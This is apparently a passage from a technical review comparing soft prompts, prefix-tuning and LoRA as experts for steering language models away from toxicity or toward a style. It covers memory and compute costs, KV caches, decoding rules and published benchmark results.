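|---|---|---|---|
| Trained numbers | 409,600 | 4.2 million | 6.74 billion |
| Storage | 0.8 MB | 8.4 MB | 13.5 GB |
| Training memory: gradients and optimiser states | 2.5 MB | 25 MB | 40 GB |
| Training memory: positions per comment that need activations | 163 | 63 | 63 |
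| Training compute per comment | 4.4 trillion operations | 1.7 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| Generation memory: extra weights | 0.8 MB | 8.4 MB | 13.5 GB |
| Generation memory: expert's KV cache at 4,096 tokens | 2.1 GB | 2.1 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Generation compute per new token, generator plus expert | 27 billion operations | 27 billion | 27 billion |

One fully fine-tuned copy of the model takes as much disk space as 16,000 soft prompts, so a moderator could keep a separate expert for every forum and every kind of abuse. For GPT-2 Large, the soft prompt has 128,000 numbers and takes 0.26 MB, while the two extra models that DExperts needs take about 3.1 GB. The saving over full fine-tuning is proportionally as large for gradients, optimiser states and the extra weights held during generation. The soft prompt doesn't reduce the KV cache or generation compute, and it needs more training compute and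 activations at more positions.

### Training memory

*Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides fine-tuning memory into four parts: the weights, a gradient for each trainable number, the optimiser's states, and activations. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for each trainable number. With everything in 16-bit form, full fine-tuning takes eight bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and four for the averages. For Llama-2 7B this comes to 54 GB before activations. Many programs keep some of these numbers in 32-bit form for accuracy, which can double the total. Soft prompt-tuning needs, also before activations, 13.5 GB for the frozen weights and only a few megabytes for the prompt, its gradients and their averages.

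Measurements on this model agree. Mao and colleagues cite a comparison by Pan and colleagues at batch size 1, where full fine-tuning needed about 60 GB of memory and LoRA about 23 GB. LoRA saved about 14 GB on gradients and 25 GB on optimiser states. Subtracting the weights from LoRA's total leaves roughly 9 GB, most of it probably activations.

Training a soft prompt still requires storing most activations, even though the model's weights are frozen. Attention, normalisation and the other non-linear steps in a transformer have derivatives that depend on their inputs, just as the derivative of x² is 2x, so the backward pass requires those values. A frozen weight matrix is like 3x, whose derivative is always 3, so a gradient can pass back through it without storing its input.

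*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule that training must store some information about every non-linear step between a trainable parameter and the loss, as well as the input of every trainable matrix. (This is a technical report written with the help of Anthropic's Claude, not a journal paper, but the rule is easy to check by hand.) A method that trains only the top layers need not store anything for the layers below them. Prompt tuning must store information throughout the network because its trainable parameters are at the start, and so must LoRA if it adapts the first layer. Unlike LoRA, prompt tuning also adds virtual tokens to every sequence, which enlarges every stored activation.

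These two effects can be put together. In LLaMA 13B, non-linear steps account for about 74% of activation memory, according to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation*. Compared with full fine-tuning, prompt tuning can therefore save about a quarter of the activation memory at each position. But for a 63-token comment it has 163 positions instead of 63:

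0.74 × 163 / 63 ≈ 1.9

By this estimate, activations take almost twice as much memory in soft prompt-tuning as in full fine-tuning. The two methods use the same amount of memory when comments are about 285 tokens long. These figures are rough because the 74% will vary with the model, the sequence length and how the program computes attention.

Activations can easily take more memory than everything else. Shi and colleagues measured LoRA on Llama-2 7B and found that gradients and optimiser states together took less than 1 GB, while activations took up to 64 GB in some configurations. Activation memory grew in proportion to both batch size and text length. In *LoRA-FA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same model on batches of 8 texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Ordinary LoRA did not fit on an 80 GB GPU. Neither did QLoRA, which compresses the frozen weights to four bits each, because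 this does little to reduce activation memory.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, LoRA-FA, did fit, at 52.2 GB. It freezes A and trains only B, so the program no longer has to store the full input of each adapted layer, only a much shorter vector. For a layer with width d and rank r, a batch of b texts with s tokens each needs this many bytes for the adapted layer's activations:

LoRA: 2bsd + 2bsr
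LoRA-FA: 2bsr

With b = 8, s = 1,024, d = 4,096 and r = 64, the first term takes 68 MB per layer and the second takes 1 MB. Prompt tuning needs neither, so LoRA-FA is the closest of these measured methods to it and can be used for a rough estimate of the soft prompt's memory. If the weights, adapters and optimiser states take about 14.5 GB of the 52.2 GB, activations take the rest, or about 4.6 MB per position. The 100 virtual tokens take 0.8 MB on disk, but at that rate they would add about 460 MB of activations for every comment in a batch. A batch of eight 63-token comments would need about 6 GB of activations and 20 GB in total, compared with about 57 GB for full fine-tuning on the same batch.

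Training a soft prompt for Llama-2 7B on short comments should take about a third of the memory of full fine-tuning and fit on a 24 GB consumer GPU. This saving is much smaller than the 16,000-fold reduction in trained parameters.

Gradient checkpointing is the usual way to reduce activation memory. It discards most activations and recomputes them in the backward pass. Yang and colleagues found that this made LoRA training on an image model about 20% slower. Researchers are still looking for methods with less overhead. Shi and colleagues store each activation matrix as the product of two small ones and cut activation memory by about 80% compared with LoRA. Their compression works on any differentiable step, so it should help with soft prompts too. *CARE-LoRA* (2026) also stores compressed activations, and each training step takes only 2% longer than with LoRA on Mistral 7B.

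*Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) lists stored activations as a major bottleneck even for LoRA and QLoRA. Zeroth-order methods avoid the backward pass and estimate the gradient by shifting the trainable parameters in a random direction and comparing the losses. This takes hardly more memory than generation does, but the estimate is noisy. An exact gradient can also be computed without a backward pass, but Li, Yang and colleagues calculate that this takes one special forward pass for each parameter, and a soft prompt has 409,600 of them.

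### Training compute

The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 2N operations for a model with N weights. The backward pass takes another 2N to carry the gradient back through the layers, and full fine-tuning takes 2N more to compute a gradient for each weight. Freezing the weights removes only this last part, so compute per token falls from 6N to 4N operations, a reduction of at most a third.

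The virtual tokens can use up that saving and more. For a comment of n tokens with 100 virtual tokens in front, the counts are:

- soft prompt: 4N(n + 100)
- LoRA: slightly more than 4Nn
- full fine-tuning: 6Nn

Training on a comment of n = 63 tokens takes 652N operations with a soft prompt and 378N with full fine-tuning. The soft prompt makes the sequence 2.6 times as long, and training takes 1.7 times as much compute. Prompt tuning takes less compute than full fine-tuning only when comments are longer than 200 tokens, and it always takes more than a small LoRA adapter. These counts leave out the comparison of queries with keys, which adds little compute for texts this short.

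They also assume that the program puts a separate copy of the soft prompt in front of each comment and processes every copy. This is wasteful, because the vectors at the virtual tokens' positions don't depend on the comment. A program could compute them once per batch, let all the comments attend to them, and sum the resulting gradients. For a batch of 32 comments, this reduces the number of positions from 5,216 to 2,116, and prompt tuning would then take 70% of the compute of full fine-tuning. Packing several comments into one sequence behind a single prompt has the same effect, provided the comments can't attend to each other.

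Operation counts predict running time only loosely. In the comparison that Mao and colleagues cite, LoRA was 1.9 times as fast as full fine-tuning, although the ratio of operation counts, 6N to 4N, is only 1.5. Part of the difference may come from the optimiser, which in full fine-tuning reads and rewrites tens of gigabytes at every step. Prompt tuning also avoids this. On small batches, a GPU may also have enough spare capacity to process the soft prompt's extra positions in little additional time. Prompt tuning could therefore be faster than full fine-tuning despite its higher operation count.

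Prefix-tuning has different memory and compute requirements because its trained vectors go directly into each layer's attention. The backbone attends to the prefix positions but doesn't have to process them in full. On Llama-2 7B, Wang, Chen and colleagues measured training speeds of 6.28 iterations per second for prefix-tuning and 8.22 for LoRA. On Qwen2.5 3B, prefix-tuning was faster, at 7.94 compared with 6.54 for LoRA. Differences of this size probably depend as much on the software as on the method.

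### The second KV cache

The KV cache holds one key and one value per layer for each earlier token. In Llama-2 7B, this takes

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 MB per token

or 2.1 GB for the full context of 4,096 tokens. The toxicity expert reads the same text as the generator but cannot use the same cache. From the second layer on, the virtual tokens have changed the vectors at every later position, so nearly all the keys and values differ. The expert needs a second cache for the whole text.

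The virtual tokens are a small part of this. Their keys and values take 52 MB and never change, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every text. The virtual tokens also occupy 100 positions of the context, which is 2.4% of Llama-2's context but almost 10% of GPT-2's 1,024 tokens.

Sharing the backbone saves a fixed 13.5 GB of weights, while the second cache grows with the number of texts the server handles at once. The next table gives the calculated memory for weights and caches when all texts have reached 4,096 tokens.

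| Texts at once | No steering | Soft-prompt expert | Fully fine-tuned expert | Saved by sharing the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6 GB | 17.8 GB | 31.2 GB | 43% |
| 8 | 30.7 GB | 47.8 GB | 61.3 GB | 22% |
| 32 | 82.2 GB | 150.9 GB | 164.4 GB | 8% |

The soft-prompt expert needs very little extra memory when generating a single text, the case that best fits Niu and colleagues' description. With seven or more long texts at once, the expert's caches take more memory than the second model would have. A busy service would therefore save little by using a soft prompt instead of a separate model, and would need almost twice as much memory as for generation without steering. Short texts need much less memory. On the usual benchmark, a prompt and its continuation have about 32 tokens, and their cache takes 17 MB.

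In many newer models, several attention heads share keys and values, which shrinks both caches. The weights then make up a larger part of total memory, so sharing them saves a larger proportion of it.

### When the second pass slows generation down

DetoxiGen doubles the operations per new token, from 2N to 4N. Whether users notice depends on what the GPU spends its time on.

An idealised GPU with roughly the speed of Nvidia's A100 reads 2,000 GB of memory per second and performs 300 trillion operations per second. To produce one token with Llama-2 7B, it must read all 13.5 GB of weights, which takes 6.7 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than 0.05 milliseconds, so reading memory takes up most of the time. If the generator and the expert share a backbone, a program can put their texts into one batch. The GPU then reads each weight once and applies it to both texts, so the second pass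 adds almost no delay. A fully fine-tuned expert has its own weights, and reading them would take another 6.7 milliseconds. A program that runs DetoxiGen's two passes one after the other also takes twice as long per token, because the GPU has to read the shared weights twice.

The delay stops being hidden in a busy service, for three reasons:

- At about 150 texts per batch, arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Beyond that point, an expert's text takes the place of a customer's text, and throughput falls towards half.
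- The GPU must also read each text's cache at every step, which takes about 1 millisecond for 4,096 tokens. With seven such caches, this takes longer than reading the weights, and the expert doubles the number of caches.
- Memory may run out before either of these limits. An 80 GB GPU has room for the weights and 30 full-length caches, which is enough for 30 texts without steering and only 15 with it.

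The start of a reply is another exception, because the generator and the expert must both process everything the user has written before the first new token. The backbone handles all these tokens in parallel, which already keeps the processor busy, so batching the generator and expert together saves no time. On the same idealised GPU, a 4,000-token text takes at least 0.18 seconds without steering and 0.36 seconds with it.

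DExperts can steer GPT-2 Large with less compute than DetoxiGen if its experts are small. With an expert and an anti-expert as large as GPT-2 Large, DExperts takes three times the compute of unsteered generation, and DetoxiGen takes twice. But DExperts also worked with experts built on GPT-2 Small, which lower its compute to 1.3 times that of unsteered generation and add only about 0.5 GB of weights.

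### Steering a large model with a small expert

The toxicity expert for Llama-2 70B can also be either a soft prompt on the 70B model itself or a separate 7B model with its own soft prompt. The table shows what each option adds to unsteered generation.

| Added cost | Soft prompt on the 70B model | Separate 7B expert |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.6 MB | 13.5 GB |
| KV cache at 4,096 tokens | 1.3 GB | 2.1 GB |
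| Operations per new token | 138 billion (100%) | 13.5 billion (10%) |
| Weights to read per step, with both texts in one batch | almost none | 13.5 GB (10%) |

The smaller model has the larger cache because Llama-2 70B shares keys and values between heads and Llama-2 7B does not.

Niu and colleagues present the small expert as the option for people who care more about latency than memory. This is right at high load, because the 7B expert adds a tenth more compute, while running the 70B model with its own soft prompt as the expert doubles it. At low load, the soft prompt can be faster. If the GPUs spend most of their time reading weights, it adds almost no delay, while the separate expert adds about 10% unless it runs in parallel on other hardware. A private user with one conversation at a time should therefore prefer the shared 70B model for both memory and speed. Only a provider with full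 batches has a reason to prefer the small expert, and it would give up a little effectiveness, since the 70B model was slightly less toxic with its own soft-prompted expert.

Even the extra 13.5 GB is small next to the 138 GB that the 70B model's weights take. The memory argument for a soft prompt is strongest when the generator barely fits on a single GPU.

### Soft prompts or LoRA

LoRA is the more serious competitor, because it also leaves the backbone frozen. A program can run the generator without the adapter and the expert with it, and both can use the same copy of W:

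generator: y = Wx
expert: y = Wx + BAx

The addition requires less than 0.1% more operations at rank 8. As with the soft prompt, both texts can go through the model in one batch, and the expert needs its own KV cache.

LoRA normally has a speed advantage that it loses in contrastive decoding. After training, a program can add BA to W permanently, so the adapted model runs exactly as fast as the original. *Dual LoRA* (2025) describes prompt-based methods, by contrast, as slowing inference. But contrastive decoding also needs the unmodified generator, so the adapter has to stay separate, because merging it would mean keeping a second copy of all the merged matrices. The slowdown from a short prompt can also be small. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that a 7B model ran at about the same speed with a prefix as without one.

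The soft prompt is ten times smaller than the LoRA adapter in the first table, but both are negligible beside a 13.5 GB backbone. At rank 64 on all the linear layers, an adapter takes 320 MB, which matters only to someone who keeps hundreds of them. On short comments, LoRA training takes less than half the compute of prompt-tuning because it adds no positions. LoRA has to store the inputs of the adapted layers, but it will usually still need less activation memory because it processes 63 positions instead of 163. Storage, memory and compute alone give little reason to choose a soft prompt over a small LoRA adapter for this job, unless the training program reuses the prompt computation across the batch.

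How much weight to give the number of trained parameters also affects published comparisons. Belanec and colleagues combine performance and cost in a single score:

PSCP = P · (1 + M_p/C_p)^(−β_p) · (1 + M_f/C_f)^(−β_f) · (1 + M_m/C_m)^(−β_m)

P is the performance on a task. M_p, M_f and M_m are the number of trained parameters, the number of operations during inference and the memory used during training. Each C is a reference value for one of these costs, and each β sets how much that cost matters. With β = 1, a cost equal to its reference value halves the score. When Belanec and colleagues lowered the importance of the parameter count, LoRA scored highest of the seven methods they tested. Their tasks were language understanding, mathematics and code, so the performance part of the score may not carry over to imitating a style. For a toxicity expert, though, the parameter count is the least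 important of the three costs, so a fair comparison should give it little weight.

Belanec and colleagues observe that people who adapt models of this type mostly use LoRA and its variants. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as the standard method and prompt tuning as a niche one that is weaker on complex tasks. Imitating abuse may not be a complex task, so a soft prompt could still be good enough. One could test this directly by training a LoRA expert and a soft-prompt expert on the same comments and comparing them under DetoxiGen's decoding rule.

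### Serving many experts from one backbone

Soft prompts and LoRA adapters both let one server handle different tasks in the same batch. With soft prompts, each text starts with its own virtual tokens, and the backbone processes every text the same way. With LoRA, the server computes Wx for the whole batch and then adds each text's own BAx, which requires software that can look up a different adapter for each text. Mao and colleagues treat serving large numbers of adapters efficiently as a separate research area, because the overhead of managing them grows with their number.

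Niu and colleagues point out that DetoxiGen could use such mixed batches to control several attributes at once, and say this would not increase latency. That is true while the GPU has spare capacity, but each further expert adds another text to the batch and another KV cache. Steering with three experts takes four times the compute of unsteered generation. For a 4,096-token conversation with Llama-2 7B, the four caches alone would take 8.6 GB.

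Contrastive decoding also requires more of the server than mixed batches do. Ordinary serving software treats the texts in a batch as independent and samples a token for each. For contrastive decoding, the server has to combine the next-token distributions of the generator and the expert, sample one token and append it to both texts. It also has to keep the two texts in the same batch at every step, even when it pauses or reorders other requests. With a soft prompt, the server must also accept vectors as input, since no sequence of real tokens produces them. Someone who can only send text to a model and get text back can't use DetoxiGen, however small the expert is.

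## Experts for style and for several attributes at once

The soft prompts so far model a style to avoid, but the same training works on a style that someone wants, such as polite or formal text. The simplest way to use such an expert is to generate directly under its soft prompt, with one pass per token. The alternative is to keep the generator and add the expert's preferences to it. Niu and colleagues propose this by reversing the sign of DetoxiGen's correction:

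q(v) = P_gen(v) + α · (P_exp(v) − P_gen(v))

They did not test this, so its behavior can only be inferred from the algebra. At α = 1, the generator's probabilities cancel and the rule returns the expert's probabilities, restricted to the generator's candidates. Below 1, it blends the two distributions. It goes beyond direct generation only above 1, where it exaggerates the expert's differences from the generator. At α = 5, it removes every token whose probability under the expert is less than 80% of its probability under the generator.

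DetoxiGen picks its candidates from the generator's most likely tokens, which suits subtraction better than addition. A style often depends on words that the generator gives little probability. An expert in pirate English could not produce "ye" when the word falls outside the generator's top 90%. If the expert puts most of its probability on words outside the candidate list, every candidate can also fall below the 0.8 cutoff, leaving nothing to sample. Picking the candidates from the expert's distribution would solve both problems.

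### What else a prompt learns from its data

A soft prompt trained for positive sentiment on favourable IMDb film reviews learns to write about films as well as to praise, just as DetoxiGen's expert probably learns the tone of comment sections along with their abuse. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on GPT-2 Medium. With a prefix for positive sentiment, the model continued "The last time" with "I saw this film was as a kid".

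Ma and colleagues' topic classifier assigned up to 98% of the IMDb reviews to science and technology, probably because it had only four news topics to choose from. Text generated under an ordinary prefix scored 90.6 out of 100 for that topic and 71.9 for the intended sentiment, while DExperts scored 76.5 for the topic and 82.0 for the sentiment. Ma and colleagues think that once a text drifts into the dataset's usual topic, other features of that dataset tend to follow, including the wrong sentiment.

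### Training opposing prefixes together

One remedy is to train prefixes for opposite attributes against each other. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, gave GPT-2 Medium one prefix per attribute, for example one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments, with trained vectors at every layer. They trained all the prefixes at once with two losses:

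L = ω₁ L_LM + ω₂ L_d

L_LM = − Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}, H_y)

L_d = − log [ p(x | H_y) / Σ_y′ p(x | H_y′) ]

H_y is the prefix for the text's own label, and the sum in L_d runs over all the prefixes. L_LM is the usual next-token loss. The fraction in L_d is the probability of the correct label, judged by how likely the text is under each prefix. When a toxic comment is equally likely under both prefixes, the fraction is 1/2 and L_d is 0.69. If the comment is 7.4 times as likely under the toxic prefix as under the non-toxic one, L_d falls to 0.13. Training can lower L_d by raising the comment's probability under the toxic prefix or by lowering it under the non-toxic one, so each prefix is also trained to make the other's data less likely.

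Without L_d, the method is ordinary prefix-tuning. Qian and colleagues found that this was enough to control sentiment and topic but was less effective against toxicity. They explain that staying non-toxic means avoiding certain words in certain contexts, which a prefix does not learn from L_LM alone. This fits the DExperts results, where generating directly from the non-toxic expert hardly lowered toxicity. When a style mainly means leaving something out, a prompt trained only on clean text is likely to be weak unless it is contrasted with the unwanted text, either in training or during generation.

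Because the contrast is built into training, generation needs only one pass per token. Qian and colleagues still got good control with just 24 labeled examples per attribute. They also tried a version without labels, in which an extra network sorted the training texts into two groups. This lowered toxicity significantly but failed for negative sentiment, possibly because the network sorted the reviews by something other than sentiment. Their toxicity test used only 203 prompts.

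However, L_d does not penalise traits that both groups of texts share. If both prefixes make film vocabulary twice as likely, the fraction in L_d stays the same, and L_LM still rewards learning that vocabulary.

### Subtracting a general prefix

Ma and colleagues deal with shared traits during generation. They train a specific prefix on the texts with the wanted attribute and a general prefix on the entire dataset, such as positive and negative reviews together. At each step, the program runs the backbone once with each prefix and samples from

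softmax(α z_spec − (α − 1) z_general)

The candidates come from the specific prefix's most likely tokens. The expression inside the softmax equals z_general + α(z_spec − z_general). This is Niu and colleagues' reversed rule, applied to logits, with the general prefix in place of the plain generator.

Ma and colleagues describe the subtraction as suppressing the shared traits. The algebra suggests something weaker. Suppose, as a simplification, that the specific prefix adds a film part f and a sentiment part s to the backbone's logits z, while the general prefix adds only f. Three ways of combining them then give:

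- specific prefix minus general prefix: z + f + αs
- specific prefix minus the plain generator: z + αf + αs
- the DExperts rule, with opposite experts that share f: z + (a multiple of s)

Focused Prefix Tuning thus amplifies the sentiment and leaves the film part at its original strength. Only the DExperts rule removes it.

The results largely agree with this. In the table, relevance is a classifier's score for the wanted attribute, and bias is how far the score for an unwanted attribute is from 50. The unwanted attribute is the science topic in the sentiment test and negative sentiment in the topic test, which used news articles.

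| Method | Sentiment: relevance | Perplexity | Bias | Topic: relevance | Perplexity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Medium | 52.9 | 68.5 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 65.1 | 14.5 |
| GeDi | 97.3 | 127.1 | – | 95.5 | 93.9 | – |
| DExperts | 82.0 | 41.6 | 26.5 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary prefix | 71.9 | 21.8 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 36.4 | 13.9 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 78.7 | 23.1 | 39.9 | 85.8 | 38.2 | 12.4 |
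| Focused Prefix Tuning | 80.3 | 20.5 | 34.8 | 86.5 | 34.1 | 12.1 |
| Focused Prefix Tuning with contrastive prefixes | 89.0 | 22.7 | 34.7 | 86.7 | 40.9 | 11.3 |
| Specific prefix minus plain GPT-2 | 67.9 | 22.4 | 40.0 | 83.7 | 37.2 | 13.7 |

On sentiment, DExperts has about the same bias as unmodified GPT-2, so its topic has hardly drifted. Contrastive prefixes alone drift almost as much as an ordinary prefix, as expected, because their loss doesn't account for shared traits. Focused Prefix Tuning reduces the drift by a little under half, more than the simple algebra predicts.

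The last row is the closest test of Niu and colleagues' proposal, since it adds the difference between an expert and the plain generator. It did worse than generating directly under the prefix on both sentiment (67.9 against 71.9) and topic (83.7 against 84.8). DetoxiGen works with probabilities instead of logits, so its reversed rule might behave differently. Still, this result is a reason to try direct generation first and to add a contrast only with a second prompt trained on similar text.

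Prefixes have much lower perplexity than unmodified GPT-2, probably because film reviews are easy to predict, and Ma and colleagues did not measure diversity. The prefix methods all score within three points of each other on topic control, and the table has no error estimates. GeDi controls both attributes better than any prefix, but its text is much less fluent. *LiFi* (2024) also describes prefix methods as efficient but weak at control.

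The exact scores may also be unreliable. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, retested twelve systems on the same datasets, averaging the scores of three classifiers for sentiment and topic. Most results were worse than the original papers had reported. The twelve systems included DExperts and GeDi but neither of the two prefix methods. Ma and colleagues used a single classifier for each attribute, which Lorandi and Belz warn can mislead.

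Combining a frozen model with two opposite prefixes could remove what the prefixes share, as DExperts does, without full fine-tuning. *Air-Decoding* (2023) uses these components for sentiment, topic and detoxification, with prefixes of length 20. The combination needs three passes per token. Focused Prefix Tuning needs only two, but it took 2.5 seconds per sample, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary prefix.

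### Rewriting toxic sentences

A learned prompt can also make a model rewrite a toxic sentence, which requires changing the style while keeping the meaning. In *You Only Prompt Once*, He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) trained prompts for T5 models on toxic sentences paired with polite versions written by people. They call the method prompt tuning, but for this task they trained vectors at every layer because this worked better than training vectors only at the input. The paper gives no figures for the difference, but the finding is a hint that input-only prompts like DetoxiGen's may be too weak for rewriting.

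The experiments used two datasets, Parallel with 886 training pairs and ParaDetox with 9,551. The table shows the average Perspective score, the word overlap with the original sentence (BLEU, here from 0 to 1) and the similarity in meaning, measured with a sentence embedding model. DetoxBART is a model fully fine-tuned on ParaDetox.

| Dataset | Version | Toxicity | BLEU | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
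| Parallel | Original sentences | 0.755 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Parallel | Human rewrites | 0.178 | 0.491 | 0.757 |
| Parallel | T5 Large, prefix | 0.396 | 0.754 | 0.881 |
| Parallel | T5 Large, fine-tuned | 0.437 | 0.795 | – |
| Parallel | DetoxBART | 0.242 | 0.708 | 0.879 |
| ParaDetox | Original sentences | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ParaDetox | Human rewrites | 0.166 | 0.633 | 0.828 |
| ParaDetox | T5 Large, prefix | 0.213 | 0.743 | 0.916 |
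| ParaDetox | DetoxBART | 0.180 | 0.688 | 0.862 |

In the direct comparison on T5 Large, the prefix removed more toxicity than fine-tuning, but its BLEU was lower. He and colleagues interpret the higher BLEU as a sign that the fine-tuned model writes more fluently. But a sentence left unchanged gets a perfect BLEU, and the human rewrites have the lowest BLEU on both datasets. The fine-tuned model may have changed less of the text, which would explain both its higher BLEU and its smaller reduction in toxicity. The comparison covers one model and 222 test sentences, so it shows at most that the two methods perform about equally well.

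The same caution applies to the claim that prefixes preserve meaning better than DetoxBART. On ParaDetox, 88 of the 2,388 outputs from T5 Large still scored above 0.7 for toxicity, and 52 of these were copies of the input. Successful rewrites can also lose meaning. One sentence compared somebody's reading comprehension to a football bat, and the model reduced it to "your reading comprehension is not good".

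The amount of training data seems to matter more than the method. When He and colleagues trained a prefix for the smaller T5 Base on ParaDetox and tested it on Parallel, toxicity fell to 0.251, close to DetoxBART's 0.242. When they trained the same model on Parallel's own 886 pairs, toxicity fell only to 0.408. Such pairs are expensive to collect, and DetoxiGen doesn't use them.

### Combining several experts

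Niu and colleagues give no rule for combining the predictions of several experts. The obvious extension adds one correction per expert:

q(v) = P_gen(v) + Σ_i α_i · (P_gen(v) − P_i(v))

Adding the experts' corrections can fail even when both experts are good. Suppose one expert generates threats and the other sexual remarks, both with α = 5. If a word is 1.6 times as likely under the threat expert as under the generator, that expert alone would give it a multiplier of 1 + 5 × (1 − 1.6) = −2 and remove it. But if the word is only half as likely under the sexual-remarks expert as under the generator, the second correction adds 2.5. The multiplier becomes 0.5, and the word stays among the candidates. A safer rule would calculate each expert's multiplier separately, set negative ones to zero and multiply the results, so that any single expert could remove a word.

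Ma and colleagues add up logits instead. For K attributes, their rule is

softmax( Σ_i [α z_spec,i − (α − 1) z_general,i] )

Each bracket includes one full copy of the backbone's own preferences, so three attributes count them three times. If the backbone makes one word twice as likely as another, the sum makes it eight times as likely. This would make the text more repetitive, but Ma and colleagues report neither perplexity nor diversity for this test. Their relevance scores were:

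| Method | Average | Non-toxic | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional Lens | 87.0 | 90.7 | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Focused Prefix Tuning | 86.5 | 93.7 | 77.8 | 88.0 |
| Contrastive prefixes, trained for the combination | 81.3 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 76.9 |
| Contrastive prefixes, concatenated | 77.0 | 92.3 | 68.0 | 70.7 |

Placing prefixes one after another works worst. *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022) searches for a region where the distributions of all the wanted attributes overlap. This method has the best average score, but adding an attribute means retraining every prefix. Focused Prefix Tuning comes close and lets users add attributes one at a time. The non-toxic column is weak evidence of how well any of the methods work, because most text from GPT-2 is harmless anyway.

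### A token that combines other tokens

A soft prompt can also be trained to combine behaviours. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) represent each behaviour, such as answering in French, with one virtual token after the user's question. Another virtual token, placed between the tokens for two behaviours, signals that both apply.

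Training copies the effect of a written instruction ("Answer in French") into the virtual token, using the same kind of KL loss that Wingate and colleagues used to compress an abusive passage. Each behaviour has 50,000 training examples, and its instruction is worded ten ways so that the token doesn't just learn one phrase.

Next, Radevski and colleagues froze the behaviour tokens and trained only the combining token, on pairs of behaviours. Because the behaviour tokens couldn't change, it had to learn something that works for many pairs. An extra loss term keeps it from becoming a copy of any one behaviour:

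L = L_KL + 0.5 · Σ_b cos²(e_and, e_b)

Here e_and is the combining token and e_b is a behaviour token. The cosine is zero when the two vectors are at right angles.

The 15 behaviours covered the answer's language, length in words, letter case and number of sentences. The combining token was trained without German, title case, answers of 70 to 90 words and answers of three sentences. The table labels a pair or triple "unseen" if it contains at least one of these four behaviours, although the combining token was not trained on any triples. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that satisfied every requested behaviour, averaged over all orders of the behaviours.

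| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Triples of seen behaviours | Unseen triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Behaviour tokens, no combining token | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Behaviour tokens with the word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Behaviour tokens with the combining token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
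| Combining token and written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

The combining token clearly helps, and the word "and" is a poor substitute. Scores drop from seen to unseen pairs partly because some of the left-out behaviours are harder to combine. Title case, for example, conflicts with the German rule of capitalising all nouns. Written instructions involve no training on pairs and still lose 19 points on the unseen ones, so a failure to generalise doesn't explain the whole drop.

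The comparison puts LoRA at a disadvantage because Radevski and colleagues trained one adapter per behaviour and merged them by a fixed formula, without any training on combinations. The fairest comparison is therefore with the row without a combining token, where the two methods are about equal on seen behaviours and the tokens are well ahead on unseen ones. Running each LoRA adapter as a separate expert and combining their predictions, instead of merging the adapters, would avoid the interference but require more passes through the model.

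Whether the tokens work better than written instructions depends on the model. On unseen pairs, the tokens were ahead by 3 points with Qwen3-14B, but behind by about 1 with Llama3-8B and by 2.5 with Gemma3-4B. Using both together was best or close to it on all seven models. When Qwen3-14B had to follow four behaviours at once, 53.5% of its answers satisfied all four with the tokens, 64.4% with written instructions and 67.5% with both. In this test, the best and worst token orders differed by an average of 60 points.

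Radevski and colleagues chose behaviours that a program can check, such as whether a text is in Spanish, and left tone and style for later work. Politeness and formality are less clear-cut because they come in degrees and overlap. Their training method also requires a model that follows the written instruction, so a chat model that refuses to write abuse could not supply the target distributions for a toxicity expert.

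### The style of one person

Recent methods for imitating personal style learn from a person's own writing, since few people could describe their style in an instruction. Adding examples to a written prompt soon stops helping. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a prompting baseline for imitating authors with up to 20 excerpts per author and found that performance peaked at five. A trained prompt can learn from far more text without getting longer.

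*Personality Latents* (2026) trains one short vector per person on that person's posts while keeping the language model frozen. A shared adapter network turns this vector into a soft prompt, and another network learns to predict the vector directly from the posts. Because everyone shares the adapter, it may learn what all posts have in common, like Ma and colleagues' general prefix, while the personal vector stores the differences.

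A soft prompt can also vary with the input. Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personal Memory*, store a user's history in a small matrix, from which a shared network builds a new soft prompt for each input. On PersonaMem, a personalisation benchmark, they report accuracy up to 54.4% above ordinary prompt tuning and up to 8.8% above LoRA, using Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion weights. The large gain over prompt tuning suggests that a fixed prompt stores many separate facts about a user poorly. The gain is weaker evidence about style, which changes little between inputs.

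A personal style can also conflict with an explicit request, for instance when a chatty writer asks for something concise and formal. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) proposes a small plug-in to balance the two. Adding two experts' corrections would not settle the conflict, because one would raise the probability of many words that the other would lower. The corrections would partly cancel out, so someone would still have to decide how much weight each style gets.

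## Learned prompts against written prompts in chat models

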